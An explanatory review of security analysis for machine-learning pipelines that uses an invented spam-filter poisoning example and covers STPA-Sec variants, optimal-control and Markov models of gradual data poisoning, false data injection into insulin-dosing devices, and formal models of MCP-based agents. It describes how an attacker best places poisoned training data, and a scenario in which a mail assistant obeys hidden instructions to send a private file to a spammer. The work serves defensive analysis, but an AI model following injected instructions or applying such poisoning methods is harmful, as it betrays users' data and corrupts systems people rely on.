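| Not given | Training installs no new filter while a new kind of spam is getting past the old one | H1 |
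| Given | Training installs a filter that delivers a domain's mail when only the domain's owner has vouched for it | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Training installs a new filter before the accounts team has discarded clicks from hijacked accounts | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A filter that delivers spam stays in use all week, although honest users started to complain on the first day | H1 |

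Each entry includes its context, because installing a new filter is normally what the provider wants. The team can reverse each entry to get a requirement. The second row, for example, becomes the requirement that training must not move a domain's mail into inboxes when all the evidence comes from accounts that the domain's owner may control.

### A poisoned filter that passes its test

In the last step, analysts explain how an unsafe control action could occur. They look for causes in the controller, its feedback, the path from the controller to the process, and the process itself. They also consider how a correct action could fail to take effect, for example when the learning team restores last week's filter but some servers keep running the new one.

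The unsafe control action in which only the domain's owner has vouched for its mail could occur even if the provider took precautions. Suppose the provider gives less weight to clicks from new accounts and limits every account to 50 clicks a week, and the learning team blocks any new filter that agrees with fewer of the week's clicks than the old one. The spammer has four old accounts and uses each to click "not spam" on 50 of the domain's messages every week. As in the earlier calculation, the third retraining would bring the domain's spam score below the delivery threshold.

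Before installing the third new filter, the provider tests it on the week's 10,000 clicked messages, again an invented number. The old and new filters each match 9,700 of the 9,800 clicks that did not come from the spammer. The old filter put the spammer's 200 messages in the spam folder, so it matches none of the spammer's clicks and scores 97%. Because the attack has worked, the new filter would deliver those messages, so it matches all 200 clicks, scores 99% and passes the test.

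No part of the system is compromised. The spammer owns the accounts and stays within the limit, the click collector records every click correctly, training follows its rule, and the learning team's comparison is correct. The weakness is that the clicks are both training's feedback about the filter and the team's feedback about training, so anyone who can distort one can distort the other. The provider could fix this by having staff label a separate set of messages for the test. Some of these messages would have to come from domains whose mail is about to move into inboxes, because a random sample of all mail might contain nothing from this spammer.

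The fix works regardless of why people click. Members of a fan club who keep clicking "not spam" on a mailing list that nobody else wants would create the same hazard without meaning any harm. Yu and colleagues compare the approach to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is. Controlling one vulnerability can stop several threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

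The comparison makes the method look better than it is, though. The fan club won't change its behaviour when staff start labelling messages, but the spammer might send only harmless newsletters until the domain has passed the test, then switch to fraud. The analyst has to anticipate such moves, and STPA-Sec offers limited help with that. Yu and colleagues cite earlier criticism by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner that it lacks guidance on deliberate causes. *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (2019), a master's thesis by Sidhu, filled this gap with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps needed to reach it. The trees gave structure to the last step of the analysis and made it easier to trace how the analyst had arrived at each scenario.

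### Versions for machine learning

The mail filter's control structure includes training, which most studies of learned systems have left out. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modelled only the system in operation, and only five dealt with security. Analysing operation alone can show that a model might give the wrong output, but the cause may lie in the data or in a decision someone made during training.

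Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of the life cycle: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It also treats the model's layers as parts of the control structure. Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Ordinary STPA can identify the failure to send the right braking signal. With the additional loops, they could trace that failure to a developer who left a secondary goal out of the reward or chose the wrong training settings. They could also trace it to an image-processing layer that threw away too much detail.

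The DeepSTPA paper rates its own method as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, and STPA as partial. It rates the time and money required as high for DeepSTPA and low for STPA. The paper gives no counts to support these ratings, and its baseline was another group's published analysis of a braking system. More findings are to be expected when an analysis draws more loops. The paper's examples are also developers' mistakes, not attacks. For the mail filter, the life-cycle loops would be worth including because the spammer acts through training. The layers matter much less because the spammer doesn't need to know anything about them.

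*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) focuses more on the people around the model. It introduces PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline developed by applying STPA to three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. Analysts using PHASE draw their boundaries around processes such as data collection, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns from them. They also list a wider range of losses than safety engineers usually do, including loss of privacy, reputation and creativity.

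In PHASE, a component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. The sepsis warning is only advice when doctors can ignore it, but it becomes a controller when the hospital requires them to act on it. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the warning model could find its accuracy acceptable and still miss the danger that a doctor trusts the model too much or misunderstands it.

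PHASE also adds scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than its safeguards change. These scenarios matter for any pipeline with changing state, but traditional STPA usually deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. Suppose the mail provider starts selling accounts in bulk to companies. The limit of 50 clicks per account may have been adequate when accounts were hard to get, but it does little to restrict a spammer who can buy a thousand of them. An analyst who repeats the analysis after the change has a good chance of noticing this. PHASE provides for repeated reviews, but it offers no way to work out how far the filter could drift between them.

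Rismani's team tested the guideline with students on a graduate course and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. They accept that three case studies cannot represent all AI systems. Their sepsis and insulin cases are at least close to real projects, and the team met monthly for eight months with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom was developing insulin-dosing algorithms. This supports the claim that STPA's concepts can describe machine learning systems, but it is weaker evidence that the analysis found most of the hazards.

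Parada (2023), in *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, an MIT thesis, applied STPA-Sec to supervised learning in general, meaning systems that learn from labelled examples as the mail filter does. Parada chose a systems approach because models with millions or billions of parameters are very hard to explain from the inside, while their interactions with the rest of the system can be analysed. The thesis makes recommendations for this whole class of systems, which limits them because the loops depend on where the labels come from. For example, hospital specialists label the data for a tumour classifier, whereas some of the people who label mail for a filter are spammers.

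### Glucose sensor, model and insulin pump

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed security application. It describes a loop in which a sensor measures a patient's blood glucose and sends the reading through a phone app to a model, often on a cloud server. The model predicts how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. The insulin changes the patient's glucose, which the sensor measures again. An attacker who sends false readings into this loop can cause a wrong dose without touching the model or the pump. Mitra and colleagues call this false data injection.

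In earlier work, the group examined 15 medical devices that use machine learning, for purposes ranging from diabetes care to cancer diagnosis. They judged 11 to be open to false data injection, with possible consequences from loss of sight to death. They reached this judgement by matching published attacks on similar models with weaknesses in the equipment and networks that each device relied on, without carrying out the attacks themselves. For about half the devices, they had to guess which learning technique the manufacturer had used. The 11 are therefore devices with a plausible route for an attack, and the number might change if the manufacturers disclosed more.

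The group then built tools to speed up this kind of analysis. SAM, its version of STPA-Sec for medical devices, starts from a template control structure that the analyst adapts to the product. The analyst uses questionnaires to establish which operating systems, communication protocols and other technologies each connected device uses, then looks these up in a public database of known vulnerabilities. A large language model then writes out the steps of a possible attack. A second tool, MedAIScout, searches the research literature for attacks on the kind of model a device contains. It found relevant vulnerabilities for four of the five devices the group tried it on. For one glucose monitoring system, it retrieved a paper about an attacker who alters mealtime readings by breaking into the radio link between meter and controller.

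The third tool, MedSafe, extracts recalls and reports of harm or malfunction from the US medical regulator's databases. The group found over 1,460 such reports about devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or results that missed a real condition. Such devices therefore already receive or produce bad data by accident, and an attacker could cause the same problems on purpose. The group also found a recall of the most serious class, over a possible security weakness in the remote controllers of insulin pumps that more than 90,000 people used.

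SAM's main demonstration is on d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. The hazard is dangerously low blood glucose, and the unsafe control action is giving too much insulin. The tool started from a known weakness in a Wi-Fi router and produced a nine-step attack that begins with finding the patient's home network and ends with the wrong dose. The attack shows what a wide boundary can reveal, because d-Nav's manufacturer neither makes nor sells the router and could easily have left it out of a list of the product's components.

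The nine steps still needed careful reading. The attacker replaces the glucose readings with false ones in the fifth step but does not calculate what the false readings should be until the sixth. SAM's steps also do not account for existing safeguards, so the analyst has to discard attacks that the product already blocks.

The output also stops at a single wrong dose, although the system is a loop. Too much insulin lowers the patient's glucose, which the next true reading would reveal, so the attacker would have to keep sending false readings until the harm was done. The number of false readings needed depends on how quickly the insulin acts and how often the sensor reports, and the nine steps include neither. The analysis started from a control loop but produced a chain of events, much like those Leveson and Thomas criticise in older methods.

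Mitra and colleagues consider only false data sent to a model in use, so their work doesn't test STPA-Sec on poisoned retraining. They also note that the automatic insulin systems then on the market did not use machine learning. They expected the near future to bring a fully automatic version of the loop, in which a learned model sets the dose and no person checks it.

### Missing rates and probabilities

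The mail filter's control structure contains some information about time, such as the fact that scoring gets no feedback until the next retraining. But the two providers compared earlier would have identical control structures, even though their filters learn at very different speeds. An entry under "too late" does not specify how many days late is dangerous. To find out, the team would need a numerical model of retraining, which STPA-Sec does not supply.

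The lack of probabilities is partly deliberate. Traditional hazard analysis estimates how likely each failure is, which assumes that failures occur at random. Leveson and Thomas argue that this assumption does not hold for software and people. They have a point about the spammer, since a deliberate plan has no natural failure rate.

The argument is much weaker for the parts of the pipeline that are random. Suppose staff label 1,000 randomly chosen messages each week, and one message in 10,000 comes from the spammer's domain. The chance that the sample contains no messages from that domain is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. An STPA-Sec analysis might well list "the sample misses the domain" as a scenario, but it would not show that this happens in most weeks rather than once a century. A provider could therefore rank its scenarios by the seriousness of the loss, but not by how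 likely they are.

Other researchers have tried to cover what the control diagram cannot by combining STPA with a second method. One paper in the survey by Qi and colleagues studied collisions between mobile robots using STPA and stochastic Petri nets, which represent events that happen after random delays. Another combined STPA with model checking, in which a program searches through the states that a system can reach.

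### Dependence on the analyst

The mail filter's control structure above treats clicks as feedback to training. Another analyst could just as reasonably draw account holders as controllers and clicks as their control actions. The four prompts would then apply to the clicks, and "not given" would lead the team directly to the honest users who never open their spam folders. In the first drawing, the team has to notice that some feedback is missing, which is harder. The choice of drawing therefore affects which threats are easy to see.

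Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists, which would add work to an already demanding method. They also admit that describing everything as control and feedback works badly for some human relationships, such as decisions that people reach together. This is a minor problem for the mail filter's weekly routine but might matter more for the meeting where two teams decide how far to trust users' clicks.

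### Leaks that change no control action

An intruder who copies the click log gets the private messages in it but changes no click, filter or delivery. Hazard H3 covers this, yet none of the control actions in the mail filter's control structure obviously leads to it. The diagram can also miss probing, because it needs no feedback arrow for the result of a test message, which goes to the spammer and not to one of the provider's controllers. Schmittner and colleagues had criticised STPA-Sec more generally for leaving out exchanges of data not directly connected to controlling a process, and for covering confidentiality poorly.

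Yu and colleagues designed their extension, STPA-DFSec, to deal with this. It keeps the four steps but replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions and the data that pass between them. Analysts consider what happens if a function does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or with a risk of leaking data, or runs at the wrong time. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, whatever calls it, its computing resources and its communication links. In the mail filter, the functions would include "store a clicked message", which can leak private mail, and "show a message in its folder", which lets a spammer learn which wording passed.

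Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that lets drivers lock and unlock a car with a phone. Every scenario from the STPA-Sec analysis had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also found others, such as an attacker tying up computing resources so that a function finishes too late. They concluded that their data-flow version is better at showing where in the system a problem occurs, while STPA-Sec is better at showing during which use of the system it occurs. They recommend the data-flow version for systems whose main asset is data, a description that fits the click log better than mail delivery.

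The same three people carried out both analyses. They argue that this makes the results comparable, but acknowledge that it may have affected them, since ideas from one analysis can easily carry over to the other. The comparison also shows that STPA-Sec can find leaks. Both analyses started from the same hazards, which included leaks of sensitive information, and the STPA-Sec analysis found that the car's door controller could expose keys or identifiers when it registered with the server. Some of the benefit may therefore come from listing confidentiality in the first step, which a team can do without changing its diagram.

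Torkildson, Li and Johnsen proposed turning the control structure into a data flow diagram by replacing its arrows with data channels. Yu and colleagues object that this can miss any flow that was not in the control structure. The mail provider would avoid this problem if it had already done the STRIDE analysis, because it could start from the nine flows in its existing diagram, including the one through which the spammer learns which messages arrived.

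## The case for modelling a pipeline as a process with changing state

State-based modelling lets the mail provider work out how many weeks of false clicks the spammer needs, which neither the STRIDE table nor the control structure did. The analyst writes down the rule f from the state equation, usually in a simplified form, and calculates the answer from it.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) divide the security analysis of a learning system into four steps. The analyst describes how the system learns and what the attacker knows and wants, sets limits on the attacker (such as a maximum share of the traffic), finds the best attack within those limits, and calculates how much that attack can achieve. They prefer proof to experiment because experiments show what happens on average, while security depends on what an attacker could make happen.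 They also think useful results have to be about particular attacks on particular algorithms.

### Attack as optimal control

Finding the best attack is a control engineering problem, like finding the steering commands that bring a ship onto its course with the least fuel. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Xiaojin Zhu, treats the learning system as the ship and the attacker as the person steering it. The right-hand column below applies this to the spam score from the earlier example, which started at 0.90 and had to fall below 0.5.

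| Control theory | Attack on a learning system | Spam score |
|---|---|---|
| State | the learner's parameters | the domain's score |
| Control input | the training data that the attacker supplies | a week's "not spam" clicks |
| Dynamics | the learner's update rule | the score moves a fifth of the way towards the week's share of "spam" clicks |
| Running cost | the attacker's effort at each step | one unit per week |
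| Terminal cost | how far the final model falls short of the intended harm | zero if the score is below 0.5, otherwise infinite |

The attacker chooses the actions a(0), …, a(T−1) that minimise

G(x(T)) + g(x(0), a(0)) + … + g(x(T−1), a(T−1))

where G is the terminal cost, g is the running cost, and each state follows from the one before by x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)). Minimising this sum amounts to maximising harm minus effort. For the spam score, the minimum is three weeks. No attack can be faster, because all the clicks in those weeks were already "not spam".

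If a system trains only once, the attacker makes a single choice, the whole training set. Control theory becomes more useful when the system learns repeatedly and the order of the attacker's actions matters. Evasion fits the same scheme if the analyst treats the message as the state and each rewording as an action. Attackers who don't know f can probe the system and use reinforcement learning to learn which actions work.

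As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting how far the attacker can control the learner. A cap on clicks per account does this directly. He also admits that f is usually complicated and that the cost of an attack may not be a simple sum over its steps. For example, a provider might close an account after its third suspicious week, and that cost depends on all three weeks together. The analyst could add the provider's record of suspicious weeks to the state, but this would make the model larger and harder to solve.

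### Poisoning a stream of data

Real attackers don't know what data will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, allow for this by modelling the attack as a Markov decision process. Such a process consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. Here the state is the learner's current parameters and the data point that has just arrived. The attacker replaces that point with another, and the learner updates on the replacement. All the randomness comes from which point arrives next.

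The cost of a step is the size of the attacker's change to the data plus a penalty for how far the model is from the attacker's goal. The cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t, with γ set to 0.99 in the experiments, so later costs count for less.

Zhang and colleagues tried two practical attackers. One estimates the data distribution from what it has seen, plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Engineers use this method, called model predictive control, in cars and chemical plants. The other uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network before the attack begins, and the network then chooses every action.

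In the first experiment, the learner grouped points on a line into two clusters. The cluster centres started at −2 and 2, and clean data would have moved them to −1 and 1. The attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. The table shows the attacker's total cost over 500 steps.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of each step separately (greedy) | 3,372 |
| Uses the trained network | 1,267 |
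| Plans ahead repeatedly | 1,265 |
| Plans ahead knowing all future data | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future raised the planner's cost by less than 1%. The greedy attacker did badly because it never made changes large enough to move the centres to their targets. The planner made large changes early, then needed only small ones to keep the centres in place.

Ten tests on real data gave similar results. The planner matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and the trained network did better. The greedy attacker was only slightly better than no attack in all ten. However, *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) found that greedy attacks can be very efficient when the attacker changes labels in small batches of data. The benefit of planning ahead therefore seems to depend on what the attacker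 can change and how heavily those changes are penalised. The same paper proved that a model's accuracy drops suddenly once the strength of the attack passes a critical value.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the optimality gap, the extra cost that an attacker pays for not knowing the true distribution of the data. If ε is the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, and C is the highest possible cost of one step, the gap is at most

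γCε / (1 − γ)²

The gap therefore shrinks as the attacker's estimate improves, but the formula is of little practical use when γ is 0.99. No attacker's total cost can exceed C/(1 − γ), or 100C, and the formula's bound on the gap is higher than that unless ε is below about 0.01. Even if the data consisted of only 100 distinct examples, the paper's guarantee would require the attacker to see over a million draws to be 95% sure of an estimate that accurate. In the real-data tests, 1,000 draws were enough for near-optimal attacks. The evidence that ignorance barely hinders an attacker therefore comes from the experiments, which used simple learners and data with at most 30 dimensions.

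These attackers could also read the learner's parameters and change every data point that arrived. The spammer can do neither, and a model of the mail filter should include both limits.

### How far a filter can drift

Suppose a simplified filter gives every message a position on a line. Honest mail averages 0, and the filter accepts any message within a distance r of its centre c, which starts at 0. Each week, retraining moves c a fraction α of the way towards the mean of that week's training mail. All honest mail enters training, and the attacker supplies a share ν of the total. The attacker wants to deliver a fraudulent message at 1.3r, which the filter will accept once c reaches 0.3r.

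The attacker's best choice is to send training mail at c + r, the farthest point in the right direction that the filter still accepts. The mean of the training mail is then ν(c + r), because honest mail contributes 0. The new centre is

c′ = (1 − α)c + αν(c + r) = [1 − α(1 − ν)]c + ανr

The change in one week, c′ − c, equals α[νr − (1 − ν)c]. The attacker's push, νr, stays constant, while the pull of honest mail, (1 − ν)c, grows as the centre moves away from 0. The two balance when

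c = νr / (1 − ν)

and the centre never passes this point. After k retrainings, it has covered a fraction 1 − [1 − α(1 − ν)]^k of the distance. The table gives the number of retrainings the attacker needs to reach 0.3r at two learning speeds.

| Attacker's share ν | Limit of the centre | Retrainings if α = 0.2 | Retrainings if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25r | never | never |
| 24% | 0.32r | 19 | 78 |
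| 30% | 0.43r | 8 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.67r | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.00r | 4 | 15 |

The threshold is the share at which ν/(1 − ν) equals 0.3, or about 23%. Below it, the attack fails however long the attacker continues. The learning speed α does not appear in the limit, so slowing down retraining delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. Because the threshold depends on the attacker's share of the mail and not the amount, an attacker could cross it without sending more mail if enough honest users left.

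### Bounds for online anomaly detection

The simplified filter is a one-dimensional version of the system that Kloft and Laskov analysed, an anomaly detector that accepts a web request if it is close enough to the average of recent ones. Their detector updates its centre after every request. It holds n requests in memory, and 1/n plays the part of α. With D as the centre's displacement in multiples of r, they proved that after i requests the expected displacement under the best attack is

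E(D) = (1 − [1 − (1 − ν)/n]^i) × ν / (1 − ν)

This is the filter's formula in different symbols, so the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), which is again about 23% for a displacement of 0.3. Kloft and Laskov also proved that, in any number of dimensions, the best training point for the attacker is always at the edge of the accepted region in the direction of the target. If a provider uses the same kind of detector, an attacker therefore can't beat the bound by arranging the training points differently.

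The limit on the attacker's share is essential because an attacker who supplies all the new data can move a detector with a fixed memory any distance. After i attack points, the detector's centre has moved i/n radii, where n is the number of points in memory. A detector that never forgets is much harder to move. Its centre moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is now the number of initial training points. To move the centre by three radii, the attacker needs 3n points against the first detector and at least 19n against the second. But a detector that never forgets also adapts poorly when honest traffic changes.

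Kloft and Laskov tested attackers with full control on real web traffic, using one attack from each of 20 classes and a detector that held 250 requests in memory. The detector replaced the stored request most similar to each new one. The attacker succeeded every time and never had to send more than 35% of the number of requests in memory, although this replacement rule might be expected to slow the attacker by keeping the memory varied.

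The formula for a limited share assumes that all honest mail enters training, even mail that the filter rejects. If the filter trains only on mail it accepts, honest messages on the far side drop out as the centre moves, and the pull back towards 0 weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe state and pauses learning when it rejects more than a fraction φ of honest traffic. They proved that the expected displacement is then at most

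[ν + φ(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − φ)]

If the attacker supplies 20% of the mail and φ is 1%, the limit is 0.26r, and the fraudulent message at 1.3r stays out. If φ is 5%, the limit is 0.32r, and the formula no longer rules out the attack. Whether a 20% cap on the attacker's share is enough may therefore depend on an alarm setting that a different team might control.

The attacker in this analysis knows the trained model at every moment, which is realistic for someone who can watch the same web traffic as the detector. The spammer knows less and would probably make slower progress, but the limit still applies to the spammer because it covers the best-informed attacker.

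### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Since 2025, researchers have extended this kind of guarantee to other learners. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability and otherwise from honest users. The attacker can see everything the learner has done so far and choose its data accordingly. Bose and colleagues do not compute the best attack. They compute an upper limit on the average harm that any such attacker can do in the long run:

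average harm ≤ the maximum over x and z of ℓ(x) + E[λ(x′)] − λ(x)

Here x is the learner's current state, z is the attacker's data point, x′ is the next state, and ℓ(x) is the harm done in state x. The analyst can choose any function of the state as λ. The rises and falls in λ cancel out over a long run, so including them does not change the average. The formula works because that average cannot exceed the maximum. A poor choice of λ gives a limit that is valid but too high to be useful.

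The same reasoning works for the simplified filter. Let the harm be the position of the centre, c, and let λ(c) = c/(α(1 − ν)). All the terms containing c then cancel, leaving νr/(1 − ν), the same limit as before. The analyst did not have to find the best attack first.

Bose and colleagues applied the method to estimating an average, to linear image classifiers, and to a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers. They included the last because helpfulness ratings may come from untrusted users. In the image tests, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less harm than the calculated limit. They also used the limits to choose safer learning settings. They leave deep networks to future work. A long-run average also does not show how soon the harm could occur.

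*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats poisoning as a game between attacker and learner over a series of tasks. It proves that a learner that verifies data from one task to the next still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. This guarantee does not cover a spammer who clicks every week, or even every tenth week, because the number of poisoned weeks then grows in proportion to the total.

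Related work deals with controllers for physical systems. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), an attacker alters the recorded data that an engineer uses to design a controller, so that the controller makes the system unstable. The attacker does not need to know the system's true equations. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the defender feeds misleading data to an attacker that is still learning how to attack. A mail provider might similarly give false results to accounts it suspects of sending test messages.

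Most of these exact results concern simple learners. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists gradual poisoning over several rounds of learning as a subject for future research.

### A weekly Markov chain

When f is too complicated to write down, the analyst can reduce the state to a few conditions and estimate how often the system moves between them. Suppose the mail filter can be clean, degraded (the attacker has shifted it, but it still blocks the fraudulent message) or breached (the message gets through). The table gives invented probabilities for these moves over one week.

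| From | To clean | To degraded | To breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Breached | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The probability of a breach within a given time is a reachability probability. If C(k) and D(k) are the probabilities of a breach within k weeks from the clean and degraded states, then

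C(k) = 0.90 C(k−1) + 0.10 D(k−1)

D(k) = 0.50 C(k−1) + 0.40 D(k−1) + 0.10

with C(0) and D(0) both zero. A filter that is clean today has no chance of a breach in the next week and a 1% chance within two weeks. Repeating the calculation for 52 weeks gives about 52%.

The average time to a breach is 70 weeks. A clean filter stays clean for 10 weeks on average. A degraded period lasts about 1.67 weeks on average and ends in a breach one time in six. The filter therefore goes through an average of six cycles, each averaging about 11.67 weeks, before a breach.

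The provider can use the same chain to compare defences. Better monitoring might raise the weekly chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.80, while stricter limits on clicks might halve the weekly chance that a clean filter becomes degraded.

| Defence | Breach within 52 weeks | Average time to breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 70 weeks |
| Recovery raised to 0.80 | 40% | 100 weeks |
| Degradation halved to 0.05 | 33% | 130 weeks |

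If the two defences cost the same, the provider should choose the stricter limits. This is not obvious from the weekly probabilities, and the ranking could change if the estimates are wrong.

An ordinary Markov chain also leaves out the attacker's ability to choose. Suppose an attacker who has degraded the filter can lie low, which reduces the weekly chance of a breach from 0.10 to 0.04 and the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.10. A degraded period now ends in a breach two times in seven instead of one in six. The probability of a breach within a year rises to about 58%, and the average time to a breach falls to 60 weeks, even though a breach is less likely in any given degraded week. An analyst who used only the first set of probabilities would underestimate the risk from an attacker who lies low. A Markov decision process avoids this error because it includes both options, so the analyst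 can calculate which is better for the attacker.

### Agents as transition systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that search files or send mail. Its state includes what it has read and what it has permission to do, and each tool call can change both. An analyst can describe these changes with a labelled transition system, which consists of states, named actions, and rules for which state can follow each action.

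*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) treats the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a process with changing state. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The state consists of the active connections between agents and servers, the information available to each agent, and each agent's permissions. The actions include discovering tools, calling them and reading data.

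They define four security properties that every possible sequence of actions should satisfy:

- A tool's definition is the same at each call as when the user approved it.
- Information does not pass to a less trusted domain without authorisation.
- An agent's permissions do not exceed those the user granted and the tools declared.
- What an agent learns from one server does not affect its calls to another without authorisation.

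Software can check the first property by storing a short digital fingerprint of each approved definition and comparing the current definition with it before every call. Acharya and Gupta also argue that, if there are finitely many trust domains and security levels, the second is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether it holds. They expect that checking the other two will need simplified models in practice.

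Suppose the mail provider adds an assistant that can read messages, open files and send replies. The spammer sends a user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them by opening a private file and mailing its contents to the spammer. The user has given the assistant permission for each of these actions. A model checker would find this attack as a path of three actions. Acharya and Gupta call such an attack capability chaining, and they propose defending against it with a policy that allows, denies or audits each ordered pair of tools. The provider could then block sending mail after opening a private file.

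Acharya and Gupta have not implemented their framework. They claim it covers 21 of 23 kinds of attack, but they base this figure on matching defences to threats on paper. One of the two exceptions is memory poisoning, in which false information in an agent's memory affects later sessions. They first say the fourth property protects against memory poisoning, but later place it outside the framework's scope. This is a serious gap for a state-based model, because memory carries an attack from one session to the next.

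The framework also has no probabilities. Probabilistic model checking adds them to the transitions and tests whether the system meets a numerical requirement. A provider might require the probability of a breach within 52 weeks to be at most 5%. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for such requirements, this is

P≤0.05 [F≤52 breached]

where F≤52 means "at some point within 52 steps". For the three-state chain, the checker would repeat the weekly calculation above, get 52%, and report that the filter fails. If the attacker can choose between actions, the checker uses the choices that make a breach most likely. It can handle far more than three states, but the number grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an agent already produce over a million combinations.

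*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It warns that the randomness of language models breaks assumptions behind classical model checking. Writing the requirements is also difficult. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. If a translation is wrong, a checker can check the system against a requirement that nobody intended. The review gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, so these methods are much less established for agents than the mathematics might suggest.

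### What the numbers add to the list of threats

The best argument for state-based modelling is that a provider can use it to work out whether a defence is strong enough. The STRIDE table listed giving less weight to clicks from new accounts as a response, but not how much less. In the simplified filter, where the attacker supplies training mail, cutting the attacker's share from 40% to 30% delays the breach from the fifth retraining to the eighth, while cutting it to 20% prevents the breach. Both cuts would appear in the table as the same response. A provider can also use the model to set a deadline for detection. If it faces a 30% share and retrains weekly, it has to notice the drift within seven weeks.

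Unlike a list of known attacks, the model also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. The drift limit applies to every possible choice of accepted training mail.

Supporters of the component-based approach can reply that the table listed the threat before anyone wrote an equation. The model includes the attacker's share ν because the analyst already knew that attackers could supply training data, and the Markov chain has a breached state because the analyst put it there. A sensible engineer could also have capped the influence of any group of accounts at, say, 5% without deriving anything, and that cap would have kept out the fraudulent message at 1.3r.

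They are right about who found the threat. The 5% cap is less convincing, because its safety depends on how far the fraudulent message is from the accepted region. If the message were at 1.05r, the threshold would be about 4.8%, and an attacker with a 5% share would eventually get it through. Without the model, an engineer would have no reason to suspect that a cap that stops the original message would let this closer one in.

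## Whether feedback creates threats that a component list misses

Supporters of component lists think that the spammer's false clicks, which the STRIDE table already included, are typical of the threats that feedback brings. They argue that an attacker has to act on some part of the pipeline and that a careful list includes that action, so feedback affects only how much harm the action does and how soon. Their opponents think that a feedback loop can let an attacker do harm through actions that the list doesn't include.

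Published attacks can show whether feedback creates threats that a component list misses. The test is whether each action the attacker took appears in the list that a competent team would have written before the attack. The list can't be written afterwards, because anyone could then add the missing rows. Any action without a row is a threat that the list missed. If every action has a row, feedback changed only the size or timing of threats that the team already knew about.

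Mistakes about size and timing can still be serious. Teams deal with the most urgent rows first, so if someone ranks false clicks low because a single click does no harm, the team may not look at that row for years.

### Slow poisoning

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning are in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), which studied a detector of unusual traffic on a large computer network. The detector used principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in which many measurements rise and fall together. It learned these patterns from past traffic and raised an alarm when new traffic did not fit them. An attacker who planned to flood a victim could first send junk along the same route, so that after the next retraining the detector would treat large swings there as normal.

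In the group's tests, a detector trained on clean data missed 4% of attacks. Junk that increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. In a slower version, which the group called the boiling frog, the attacker sent a little more junk each week while the detector kept retraining. Weekly increases of 5% over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of getting past the detector. Letting the detector learn more patterns did not help.

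A component list for this detector would have included outsiders whose traffic ends up in the training data, but it would have been less help in choosing a defence. If the operator compares each week with the week before, a 5% rise may look like ordinary growth. The cumulative increase is visible only in a comparison with a fixed period from before the attack.

Slow poisoning does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested detectors for industrial control systems that used autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings. These detectors raise an alarm when they reproduce a new reading badly. Although they kept learning during use, they were harder to poison than learned systems in some other fields. In a data flow diagram, they would look the same as detectors that are easier to poison.

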